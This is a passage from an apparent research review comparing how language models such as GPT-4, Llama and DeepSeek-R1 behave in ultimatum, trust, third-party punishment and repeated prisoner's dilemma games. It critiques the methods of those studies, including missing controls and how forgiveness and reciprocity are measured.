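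People in the original experiment offered 24% of the money when the sum was 20 rupees, 12% when it was 20,000, and about 19% overall. This is far below the usual 40%, because Andersen and colleagues chose wording to encourage low offers. GPT-5.1's 45% is therefore high for this experiment but ordinary for the ultimatum game in general. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the sum grew, as people's did, but its offers started at 6% and ended at zero.

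In two examples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 considered the risk of rejection. It recognised the game, recalled that people often reject offers below 20%, and weighed this against the prompt's advice to offer one rupee. Both times it offered 5 rupees out of 20, though one rupee was the most common offer across all its answers. This reasoning is strategic, but it relies on remembered facts about the experiment as much as on any view of the responder.

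### Do models reject low offers?

The proposer moves first and has nothing to reciprocate, so negative reciprocity can only appear in the responder's decision. Most models are lenient responders. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, and three of the other models Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept less than 20% on average. The exceptions are Mistral, which required close to half, and the smaller Llama. Llama required at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI and would accept almost anything.

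Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B split whole amounts from pots of 2 to 10. As a responder, it accepted nearly every positive offer, but they estimate its α at 0.454, which would mean rejecting anything below about 24% of the pot. The small pots probably explain this high estimate. In a pot of 3, the lowest positive offer is a third, so accepting it is compatible with an α as high as 1. If the model accepts 1 out of 10, its α is at most 0.125 and could well be zero.

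Corazzini and colleagues also estimate β, the weight on being ahead of the other player, at 0.542 from Gemma-7B's average offer, and interpret it as guilt. But the model offered close to half in a game where the other player could reject the offer, so a strategy of avoiding rejection would produce the same offers.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, gave 17 open models a fixed offer of 8 euros out of 40. The models accepted it 80.4% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the 2,087 people who had faced the same offer. The averages match mostly by coincidence, since the models differed widely. Five accepted in every case, whatever personality the prompt assigned them, while an older Llama model accepted only about 20% of the time.

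The assigned personalities ranged from cooperative to ruthless. Models given the most cooperative description rejected the offer 31% of the time, compared with 8% for those given a personality in the middle of the scale. This is consistent with rejecting offers out of concern for fairness, but the description also told the models to prioritise fairness, so they may just have been following instructions. Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves on whether selfish people reject more or less often than others, so their comparison of models with people by personality is hard to use.

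In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models rejected more offers under induced sadness or disgust than in a neutral state, and people shift in the same direction. The models may have learned this result from descriptions of it, since the ultimatum game is so widely studied. Araujo and Uhlig think that copying from the experimental literature had little or no effect on their own results, but they base this on the reasons the models wrote.

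A high acceptance rate doesn't show that a model is selfish, because an altruistic responder would also accept a bad offer to avoid taking money away from the proposer. A model that gives away most of its money in the dictator game should accept an offer of 20 out of 100 for the same reason. If a model has no use for money, it loses nothing of value by rejecting an offer, so the rejection isn't costly punishment in the usual sense. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a related view, that a machine's rejection has no social meaning because the machine isn't enforcing a norm.

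People generally treat human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they give up more money when the algorithm's earnings go to a human (Ozkes and Hanaki, 2024, *Ultimatum bargaining*). If responders punish unkindness, one might expect them to be harsher on a person, since a program presumably has no intentions. Araujo and Uhlig's models had no common pattern. The smaller Llama demanded about 13 points more from a human proposer than from an AI, while the larger Llama demanded about 15 points less. Whom the model acts for seems to matter more in Gu's experiment, where all five chatbots demanded 11 to 26 points more on behalf of a person than for themselves.

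Araujo and Uhlig, Corazzini and colleagues, and Ferraz and colleagues didn't test whether their models reject the same split less often when it comes from a lottery instead of another player. The rejections they observed could therefore come from inequity aversion, a rule against unequal splits or negative reciprocity.

### Punishment by an onlooker

Models look far less lenient when they see someone else treated unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 model "agents" in a game where an onlooker can pay to punish. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each played 1,017 of these agents, and each agent was given the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

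In each round, two players have earned 30 points together, and the first player divides them. The split is either equal or favours the first player, from 16–14 up to 20–10, and the second player can't refuse it. The onlooker then gets 10 points and can pay between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Punishing doesn't change the second player's earnings. Each participant saw all 60 combinations of split and price, and rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before and after each choice.

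All four models punished more than people did. The odds that o3-mini punished were about 12 times the human odds, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment was much closer to all-or-nothing, rising sharply when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and staying high up to 20–10. Price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive.

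The models seem to apply a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. The onlooker's dislike of being behind can't explain the jump. The onlooker has 10 points, so the first player's lead over them grows only from 5 points after an equal split to 6 after a 16–14 split, which should hardly matter.

To measure how much weight each participant put on emotion and cost, Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the price, and ratings of how pleasant and how intense the participant's feelings were. They calculated how much each of these four factors contributed to the predictions. For people, unfairness contributed 34%, price 31%, pleasantness 21% and intensity 14%. For the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, pleasantness contributed 43% and 41%. For GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, unfairness contributed most. Price contributed 11 to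 28% in the four models, less than in people. Overall, the two reasoning models were still closer to people than the other two.

These percentages describe what predicts a choice, which may differ from what causes it. If a model's emotion rating is negative for almost every unequal split, the rating and the split carry nearly the same information, so the method cannot reliably separate their contributions to the prediction.

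Wu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without the questions about feelings, and both people and models punished less. The questions had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini. People who answered arithmetic questions instead did not punish more, so the pause before choosing doesn't explain the effect in people.

Wu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the models use something like emotion to decide, and argue that it rules out mere patterns picked up from training text. The second claim goes too far, because a model that has just written down a strongly negative feeling has that text in its context when it chooses, and in human writing people who say they are outraged usually go on to act like it. The experiment shows that writing about a feeling changes the decision, but not that a feeling-like state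 existed before the model wrote about it.

Onlooker punishment is also closer to enforcing a norm than to negative reciprocity, because the onlooker hasn't been treated unkindly. This may be why models that would accept a bad offer for themselves could still punish one made to somebody else, though no single model has played both roles in these experiments. Responders are usually asked how little money they would accept, which invites a textbook answer, while onlookers are asked whether to punish an unfair person. Human onlookers also had a little money at stake. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost them 0.09 yuan, whereas the models lost only points.

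## Trust and repayment in the trust game

A responder in the ultimatum game can punish but has no way to repay a favour. To study positive reciprocity, researchers need a game in which one player first does something kind for another, and most use the trust game. They usually treat the amount sent as trust and the amount returned as reciprocity, but both can include plain generosity.

### What one round can show

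Suppose both players start with 10 dollars and the sender passes 5, which is tripled, leaving the sender with 5 and the receiver with 25. The receiver returns 7, so the sender finishes with 12 and the receiver with 18. The sender's transfer looks like trust because there was no guarantee of getting anything back, and the receiver's looks like repayment because the sender had just made them 15 dollars richer.

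But the receiver might have returned the 7 dollars anyway. Before returning anything, the receiver is 20 dollars ahead, and someone who dislikes being ahead wants to narrow that gap however it came about. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a receiver with β above 0.5 returns 10 dollars, leaving both players with 15. For any amount sent, this receiver returns twice that amount, or two thirds of the tripled money. So even a return that rises with the amount sent isn't proof of reciprocity.

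The amount returned also depends on the starting sums. If only the sender starts with 10 dollars, the same round leaves the sender with 5 and the receiver with 15. The inequity-averse receiver then returns only 5, a third of the tripled money, although their preferences haven't changed.

James Cox's control deals with this problem by giving people the same sums without the favour. In Cox's 2004 experiment, 32 pairs played the ordinary trust game. For another 32 pairs, the experimenter set the starting sums to match what the trust game pairs had after the sender's move, which in the round above would be 5 dollars for one person and 25 for the other. The second person could then give money to the first, without knowing that the sums came from anyone's decision.

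Cox also ran a control for senders, in which the experimenter still tripled the money but the receiver couldn't return any. Of 30 senders, 19 sent money anyway. The average transfer was about $3.60, compared with $6.00 in the trust game, so roughly 40% of the money sent depended on the chance of a return.

The receivers' result is much less secure. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated all three games online with starting sums of one dollar. Receivers returned 34% of the money in the trust game and 29% in the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drucker and colleagues (2026) also found no significant difference for receivers in their online replication. However, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, found reciprocity after accounting for how unequal the players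 were before the receiver chose.

### How much models send, and why

Cox's control for senders is easy to run on a language model, and several studies include it. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna, all released in 2022 or 2023. Each model played 53 invented people, each with a name, age, job and background, and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount.

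GPT-4 sent an average of 6.9 dollars out of 10 in the trust game and 6.3 when the receiver couldn't return anything. Xie, Chen and colleagues call this human-like anticipation of reciprocity, because people also send more in the trust game. But the chance of a return accounts for about 9% of what GPT-4 sent, compared with 40% for people, and the difference between GPT-4's two averages is only borderline significant. GPT-4 looks mostly generous here and only slightly trusting. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B didn't send more in the trust game.

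A second test gave clearer evidence that GPT-4 treats people differently from chance. The model, playing invented people, could take a fixed sum or risk it with a 46% chance of winning. When the outcome depended on another player's choice, 72% of the invented people took the risk, compared with 21% when it was a plain gamble. Among real people, the figures were 54% and 29%.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) also found that simulated agents sent more when the receiver could return money. By contrast, *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. A fall in the amount sent could mean that the newer models are less trusting, less generous, or better at working out that a selfish sender sends nothing.

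Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's assumptions about people by training copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about chatbot users. The documents for one copy described users who mostly want to help others, and those for another described users who mostly exploit others. Each copy then played the sender, sometimes with a record of how the other player had treated earlier senders.

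The copy trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents to a person with a record of poor returns over ten exchanges. It sent 7.19 dollars when a random device with the same record decided the return. A sender who cared only about money would send nothing in either case, because the record predicts a loss. The copy seems to have been avoiding exploitative people rather than losses. A second model, OLMo, also sent more to the device than to the person after this training, but the difference was smaller (3.5 dollars versus 1.5).

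The amounts sent also didn't follow the forecasts closely. After a record of generous returns from a chatbot user, both Qwen copies forecast that they would get back about 15 dollars if they sent everything, but one sent 8.6 dollars and the other 3.7. So the amount a model sends isn't a reliable measure of how much it expects the other player to repay.

### How much models return

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in both roles between November 2023 and January 2024. In the one-shot game, the models sent about as much as people did. They returned 23 to 32%, compared with 17% for the human comparison group.

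The human figure is surprisingly low compared with the usual 37%. Those players may have been unusually selfish, or the percentages may be calculated from different totals. Compared with the 37%, the models return less than people, not more. The study also asked the models to play as selfish people, and even then they sent and returned more than strategy alone would explain. That rules out pure self-interest, but it doesn't distinguish repayment from generosity. The researchers used the dictator game to sort the human players into types and didn't give it to the models.

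When the same players met repeatedly, the models' repayments differed significantly from people's. Only Claude, without any assigned character, sent more than 60% of its endowment in the first round, as people did.

Xie, Chen and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 players repeat the game, and found them more human-like. In 16 pairs, they looked for three patterns that they had seen in human data:

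| Pattern over the rounds | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver usually returns more than the sender passed | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| The returned share of the tripled money stays stable | 87.5% | 56.25% |
| The amounts don't jump around from round to round | 100% | 43.75% |

None of these patterns requires reciprocity. A receiver who always returns half of the tripled money, whatever the sender does, satisfies the first two. The inequity-averse receiver from the worked round also satisfies them, because it always returns two thirds.

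In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) had five leading models from mid-2024 play the dictator game and the receiver's role in the trust game. As dictators, most gave away 50 of 100 dollars. As receivers of a 50-dollar investment that had tripled to 150 dollars, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return 100 dollars, which equals the investment plus half of the 100-dollar profit. This was two thirds of the tripled money, a much larger share than either model gave as a dictator.

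The extra money may not reflect reciprocity, because the two games start from different positions. A dictator divides a single sum, while a receiver holds 150 dollars that began as the other player's 50. If both players in the trust game had started with 100 dollars, returning 100 would leave them with equal amounts, so a player who only dislikes inequality would also return 100.

### Eliciting what a model expects

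In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried to measure a model's trustworthiness prior, which is the probability it assigns, before seeing any evidence, to each share a receiver might return. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families.

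Their method, iterated in-context learning, feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples. It works like this:

1. The researchers pick a starting share, such as 90%.
2. A program makes up five past rounds, in which senders passed 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars. Each tripled dollar has a 90% chance of going back.
3. The model reads the five rounds and predicts what share a new receiver would return.
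4. The program uses that prediction as the share for the next five made-up rounds, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

The model never sees more than five rounds, so its own expectations keep pulling the predictions in one direction. Yan and colleagues describe a learner's prior with two numbers, α and β, which have nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's weights. After seeing some rounds, the learner predicts this share:

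(α + dollars returned) / (α + β + dollars received)

Suppose α is 10 and β is 15, so the learner expects 40% before seeing any data. The five rounds contain 75 tripled dollars. If receivers returned 90% of them, the learner predicts (10 + 67.5) / (10 + 15 + 75), or 77.5%. The next prediction is about 68%, and after ten cycles it is about 43%. Individual chains vary by chance, and the distribution of their answers estimates the prior.

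Yan and colleagues started 30 chains at each of nine shares from 10% to 90%, for 270 chains per model. The answers usually stopped depending on the starting share within 20 cycles. The centre of the estimate is more reliable than its spread, because the method recovers the exact spread only if the model picks each share at random with the probability it assigns to that share. If the model gives its average estimate instead, the spread comes out too narrow. In the example above, the variance would be less than half the true variance.

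They then tested whether the prior predicts what a model does as a receiver. GPT-4.1 was shown one past round and decided how much to return as the receiver. They used the formula above to predict its decision with three priors. RMSD is the typical size of the error, so lower is better, and a correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Prior in the formula | RMSD | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns |
|---|---|---|
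| Every share equally likely | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human trust-game data | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's own elicited prior | 0.119 | 0.823 |

The elicited prior did best, but only slightly better than the human one. Even the uninformative prior gives a correlation of 0.79, so a large part of the formula's success comes from the past round that GPT-4.1 had just read. GPT-4.1 returned more when it had seen another receiver return more, which looks like following a norm. The formula doesn't include how kindly the sender treated this receiver, and it predicts the same returned share whether the sender passed 1 dollar or 8. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the share might change with the investment. If it does, that change would be a better place to look for reciprocity than the formula's fit.

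GPT-4.1 was the closest to people of the 20 models. Its prior had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130 from the human data (0 means identical distributions). People returned 37.2% on average in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than that, and Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks. Models that did worse on a safety benchmark tended to be closer to people, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.039), and the other two benchmarks showed no relationship.

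The comparison with people has some problems. Johnson and Mislin pooled whole experiments, so the human spread shows how much experiments differ, and individual people probably differ much more. The model was also prompted to imagine being a behavioural economist and predict what "player B" would return. A model trained on text about trust games could simply repeat the 37% figure. The prior therefore reflects what a model predicts people do at least as much as what it would do itself.

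In a second experiment, GPT-4.1's predictions depended on how warm and competent the sender was described as being. It predicted a return of about 18% for a sender who was neither. Competence alone raised this by 2 percentage points, warmth alone raised it by 16, and the two together raised it to about 45%. The investments were the same each time, so the model was responding to the sender's character and not to the amount invested.

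### The control that is missing for receivers

None of these trust-game studies gave a model Cox's control for receivers. The dictator versions in Xie, Chen and colleagues and in Kumar and colleagues test the sender, and the dictator game in Xie, Liu and colleagues uses different sums. We therefore can't say how much of any model's return is repayment. A return of 30% could come from reciprocity, altruism, inequity aversion or a memory of what people usually do.

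In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models play games such as the dictator game. They report that most models' choices fit both direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity, which means rewarding people for how they treated others. This makes reciprocity in the trust game more plausible, but doesn't show how much of a receiver's return is due to reciprocity.

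A researcher could easily run the missing test by telling a model that it has 25 dollars and another player has 5, asking as a control how much it would give, and comparing the answer with what it returns after a sender passes 5. But a model may recognise the trust game and not the control, and return more simply because receivers are expected to. A better control would keep the story but have a random device choose how much the sender passes. The sums and wording would then be almost identical, and only the sender's decision to be kind would be missing.

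## Unforgiving play after a single defection

Forgiveness, meaning a return to cooperation after the other player has defected, only appears in repeated play. A one-round trust game, for example, ends before either player can make up for treating the other badly. The best-known result about forgiveness comes from a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues ran with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4's opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine.

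Akata and colleagues posted this result in May 2023 and published it in a journal two years later, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with better models. The result still matters because the same test can mislead when researchers apply it to newer models.

### What five models did against three simple programs

Akata and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 (the version with 70 billion parameters) and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. All of them knew that there would be ten rounds, and the payoffs were the 8, 5, 10 and 0 points described earlier. The models played each other and three programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected only in round one. This table gives the number of rounds, out of ten, in which each model defected:

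| Model | Program always cooperates | Program defects once | Program always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program that always cooperates is a useful control, because a model that defects against it isn't retaliating. Claude 2 defected nine times against this program, so its eight defections against the defect-once program probably weren't retaliation either. GPT-4 is the only one of the five models that never defected against the cooperator and nearly always defected against the other two programs.

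Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round with every opponent, and scored zero against the program that always defected. Their apparent forgiveness may not have been a response to the game at all, since they also gave one constant answer throughout a second game with different payoffs. Akata and colleagues excluded several smaller open models for picking the first option in the list more than 95% of the time, and a milder form of the same bias could explain these results.

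The exception is text-davinci-003. It retaliated only once against the defect-once program and then cooperated for the rest of the game, as a forgiving player would. But it also defected against the unconditional cooperator in nine rounds out of ten, so it's hard to call it forgiving.

GPT-4 treated text-davinci-003 much as it treated the program. GPT-4 scored 83 points in their game and text-davinci-003 scored 23. Those scores are consistent with text-davinci-003 defecting in round two, GPT-4 defecting from round three to the end, and text-davinci-003 cooperating in seven of those last eight rounds.

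Akata and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer each time. Each number in the table therefore comes from a single game, not an average over many.

### What unforgiving play earns

In the first round of its game with the defect-once program, GPT-4 scored 0 points and the program scored 10. These scores were reversed in every later round, so GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the program with 10.

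If GPT-4 had retaliated once and then cooperated, as text-davinci-003 did, it would have scored 0 + 10 + 8 × 8 = 74 points. The program would also have scored 74, for a total of 148. Because GPT-4 did not forgive the program, it scored 16 more points and the program scored 64 fewer.

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4's play as unforgiving and selfish. Those are two different explanations, and GPT-4's play against this opponent would look the same under either. The opponent is a program that cooperates from round two whatever GPT-4 does, so defecting doesn't reduce GPT-4's later points. A player with a grudge and a player who only wants as many points as possible would both defect in all nine remaining rounds.

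An opponent that hits back would separate the two. Suppose the program defects in round one and from then on copies the model's previous move. Here is what four plans would earn against each opponent, with the model's points first and the program's second:

| The model's plan | Program cooperates from round two regardless | Program copies the model from round two |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in all ten rounds | 95 and 5 | 50 and 50 |
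| Cooperate once, then always defect | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
| Cooperate, retaliate once, then cooperate | 74 and 74 | 66 and 76 |
| Cooperate in all ten rounds | 72 and 82 | 72 and 82 |

Against the copying program, the model's unforgiving play earns it 22 points fewer than forgiving at once would. A selfish player who understood the opponent would forgive immediately, defect only in round ten, and score 74 points. Phelps and Russell used this kind of opponent in 2023, but they tested GPT-3.5 playing assigned characters, so their games don't settle the question for GPT-4.

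Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 wasn't simply maximizing its points. It cooperated with the unconditional cooperator even in round ten, when defecting would have earned it two more points and could not have been punished. Akata and colleagues report that, in further experiments, GPT-4 didn't adjust its play in the last round.

GPT-4 also seems to have misjudged the effect of an uncertain ending. In theory, selfish players find it easier to cooperate when they don't know which round is the last, because backward induction requires a known last round. But Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that, in Akata and colleagues' supplementary results, GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt gave a probability that the game would end, even a very small one. It cooperated when the last round was known, although a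 selfish player would defect in that case.

GPT-4's play in the standard ten-round games fits grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Pal and colleagues found grim trigger in the later GPT-4o too. GPT-4 could have followed that rule out of something like resentment or because game theory texts discuss it so often, and its moves would be the same either way.

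*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) is sometimes taken as evidence that GPT-4 is unforgiving after a single defection, but its result concerns mutual defection. It had GPT-4 play five rounds as fair and selfish characters, and neither character was likely to go back to cooperating after a round in which both players had defected. Whoever cooperates first in that situation risks being exploited again. In Akata and colleagues' game, the opponent had already gone back to cooperating, so GPT-4 risked much less by doing the same.

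### Changing what GPT-4 reads

Akata and colleagues checked whether the result came from their particular prompt. They used three pairs of letters for the options and described the winnings as points, dollars or coins. In seven of these nine versions, GPT-4 and the defect-once program both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds; the two exceptions used coins. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options, wrote the payoffs in words, lengthened the game, set it in two cover stories and added explicit goals. They concluded that no feature of the prompt explained the unforgiving play.

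That conclusion seems mostly right, but the exceptions are puzzling. Switching the payoffs from points to coins doesn't change the game, so a model firmly disposed not to forgive should have remained unforgiving.

Another possibility was that GPT-4 hadn't recognized that its opponent would cooperate again. To test this, Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. Defecting every round against this opponent earns 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 points, the highest possible score.

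This is the best evidence for the selfish interpretation. GPT-4 defected in round one, before the program had done anything to it, whereas it had opened by cooperating when it lacked the extra information. Maximizing points accounts for all ten moves, so it is strained to explain the first defection as advance retaliation for one GPT-4 knew was coming.

A preference for equal outcomes, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes it, doesn't explain GPT-4's choices, because no single value of β fits both games. In one game, GPT-4 defected despite having information that the program would cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, which suggests a β no higher than the game's cut-off of 0.2. In the other, it cooperated in round ten with a program that had cooperated nine times in a row, which suggests a β above 0.2.

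GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. They took the idea from a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, in which people were more likely to forgive a defection if they knew that moves could be accidental. According to the 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three. This means it retaliated once, so it would have earned 74 points instead of 90.

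A player who reacts to intentions would forgive a defection after being told that the other player can make mistakes, because a mistake isn't unkind. A selfish player might forgive it too, if the mention of mistakes made them think that the other player was a cooperator worth keeping. A less interesting explanation is that the sentence about mistakes works as a hint. People seldom bring up another person's mistakes like this unless they want leniency, and chatbots learn to pick up on what their users want. Akata and colleagues could have checked this by adding that mistakes happen but that this defection was deliberate. If GPT-4 had still forgiven it, the hint would be the likelier cause.

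### GPT-4 against people

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play GPT-4 for ten rounds. The participants knew that their opponent might be a person or a machine. They played two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players do well only if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. They earned a small bonus for each point, up to £2 over both games.

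For some of the participants, GPT-4 had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own, a method Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought prompting. They had developed it for the coordination game, where GPT-4 could predict that an opponent would alternate between the options but didn't alternate itself until it had to write out its prediction.

In the prisoner's dilemma, prediction slightly increased the rate at which both players cooperated (a coefficient of 0.24, p = 0.01), but scores hardly changed. These two results are compatible. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, it would raise a mutual cooperation rate of 50% to about 56%. A player gains 3 points when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection, so making that change in six of every hundred rounds would add less than 0.2 points per round on average. The measured difference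 in scores was 0.10 points (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.51), so the experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size.

Participants were also more likely to think that the version of GPT-4 that made predictions was a person.

However, the experiment doesn't measure forgiveness. The people chose their own moves, so there was no planned defection to forgive, and joint cooperation can rise just because fewer people defect. Nobody played against another person, so the results can't show whether GPT-4 was harsher than a human opponent would have been.

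### More forgiving models in a longer game

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Nicer Than Humans*. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 (both with 70 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, and repeated each game 100 times. The opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's version (3, 1, 5 and 0 points).

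Llama 2 almost never cooperated with an opponent that cooperated in up to 40% of rounds, and mostly cooperated once that rate reached 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected, and didn't cooperate fully even with one that never defected. In the 2025 version of their paper, Fontana and colleagues describe both models as especially forgiving when the opponent defects less than 30% of the time. Pal and colleagues mistakenly describe the 30% as a cooperation rate, which would make the models look far more lenient than they were.

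Llama 3 cooperated in under 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did. Grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever after the opponent's first defection, would produce a similar pattern. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time first defects around the tenth round on average, so a grim trigger player would cooperate with it in about 10 rounds out of 100. Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with several well-known strategies, and grim trigger matched Llama 3 best at every level of opponent hostility.

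The title's claim that the models are "nicer than humans" is less certain than the differences between the models, because Fontana and colleagues didn't have people play their game. They compared the models with earlier experiments in which people often played without a fixed last round and against other people, who react to their opponent's moves.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because of which models they tested. Fontana and colleagues didn't test GPT-4, and Akata and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. Llama 3 and GPT-4 played similarly, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Each group found at least one model that stopped cooperating after a defection and at least one that didn't.

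Llama 2, the only model in both studies, never defected in Akata and colleagues' games, even against the program that always defected. But Fontana and colleagues found that it settled into constant defection against the same kind of opponent within 5 to 10 rounds. The rules of the prisoner's dilemma are the same in both studies, so something else in the set-up must explain the difference.

The prompts differed in many ways. Akata and colleagues labeled the options with neutral letters and accepted a single letter as the answer. Fontana and colleagues called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", asked for a reason with each choice, and told the models that a player's objective is to get as many points as possible in the long run. They also tested whether the models understood the rules and the history. Llama 2 made mistakes adding up past scores, but it answered nearly all such questions correctly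 once the prompt included running totals. Better information could explain why Llama 2 responded to its opponent in one study and apparently ignored it in the other.

The moral connotations of "cooperate" could also make a model more lenient, but the payoffs and the stated objective should make it less lenient. A random opponent never retaliates, so defecting in every round is best. Against one that cooperates 90% of the time, always defecting earns about 460 points in 100 rounds and always cooperating earns about 270. A model that forgives this opponent loses around 40% of the points it could have earned, compared with 20% for a model that immediately forgives the defect-once program. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving even though they lost a larger share of points by it and were instructed to score as highly as possible.

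Llama 2's play also depended on how much of the history it saw. Fontana and colleagues showed the models only the last ten rounds, along with the totals. When given the full history, Llama 2 at first defected against an opponent that always defected, but it gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. This wasn't forgiveness in any useful sense, because the opponent never stopped defecting. Fontana and colleagues attributed it to a preference for positive words and difficulty using long prompts, and they chose the ten-round window partly because it removed the problem. The other two models played the same way regardless of the history's length.

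The studies measure forgiveness after different kinds of offence. The defect-once program defects in the first round, and in a ten-round game that defection stays in the model's prompt to the end. Fontana and colleagues' opponent defects at random throughout, so a single defection usually comes among many cooperative moves and soon drops out of the detailed history. Their forgiveness score rises when a model returns to cooperation and falls when the opponent cooperates again but the model keeps defecting. A model that chooses partly at random, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done, will return to cooperation fairly often without responding to the opponent's change of behaviour.

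## Strategies of recent models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A game against a single opponent reveals only part of a player's strategy. GPT-4 wouldn't cooperate again with a program that had defected once, but the program never retaliated, so the game didn't show how GPT-4 would treat one that did. In January 2026, Pal and colleagues instead asked each of five newer models for its move after every possible outcome of the previous round. Each model's answers form a complete strategy, from which one can calculate how the model would do against any opponent.

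Three months later, Affonso used the more common method of having models play actual games, and tested 25 models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the only model in both studies, and its results differ so much that comparing them is a useful check on both methods.

### Five numbers that describe a strategy

In a memory-one strategy, a player's chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round's outcome. The strategy consists of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Each outcome is written as two letters, C for cooperate and D for defect, with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

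| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | small | 1 | small |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Grim trigger can punish a defection forever while remembering only the last round. Once it has defected, the last round is always DC or DD, and it defects after both, so it never returns to cooperation.

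Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. With the usual payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector, the good results are 3 and 5. The strategy therefore keeps defecting against an opponent who doesn't retaliate.

Forgiver defects only after CD. It always retaliates for one round, then cooperates again whatever the other player did in that round.

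### What the five models answered

Pal and colleagues used the payoffs above, called the moves L and R, and described the game as an interaction with "another agent" over "several rounds". They stated the previous round's result and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They asked each of the five questions 50 times. These are the percentages of answers in which each model cooperated:

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
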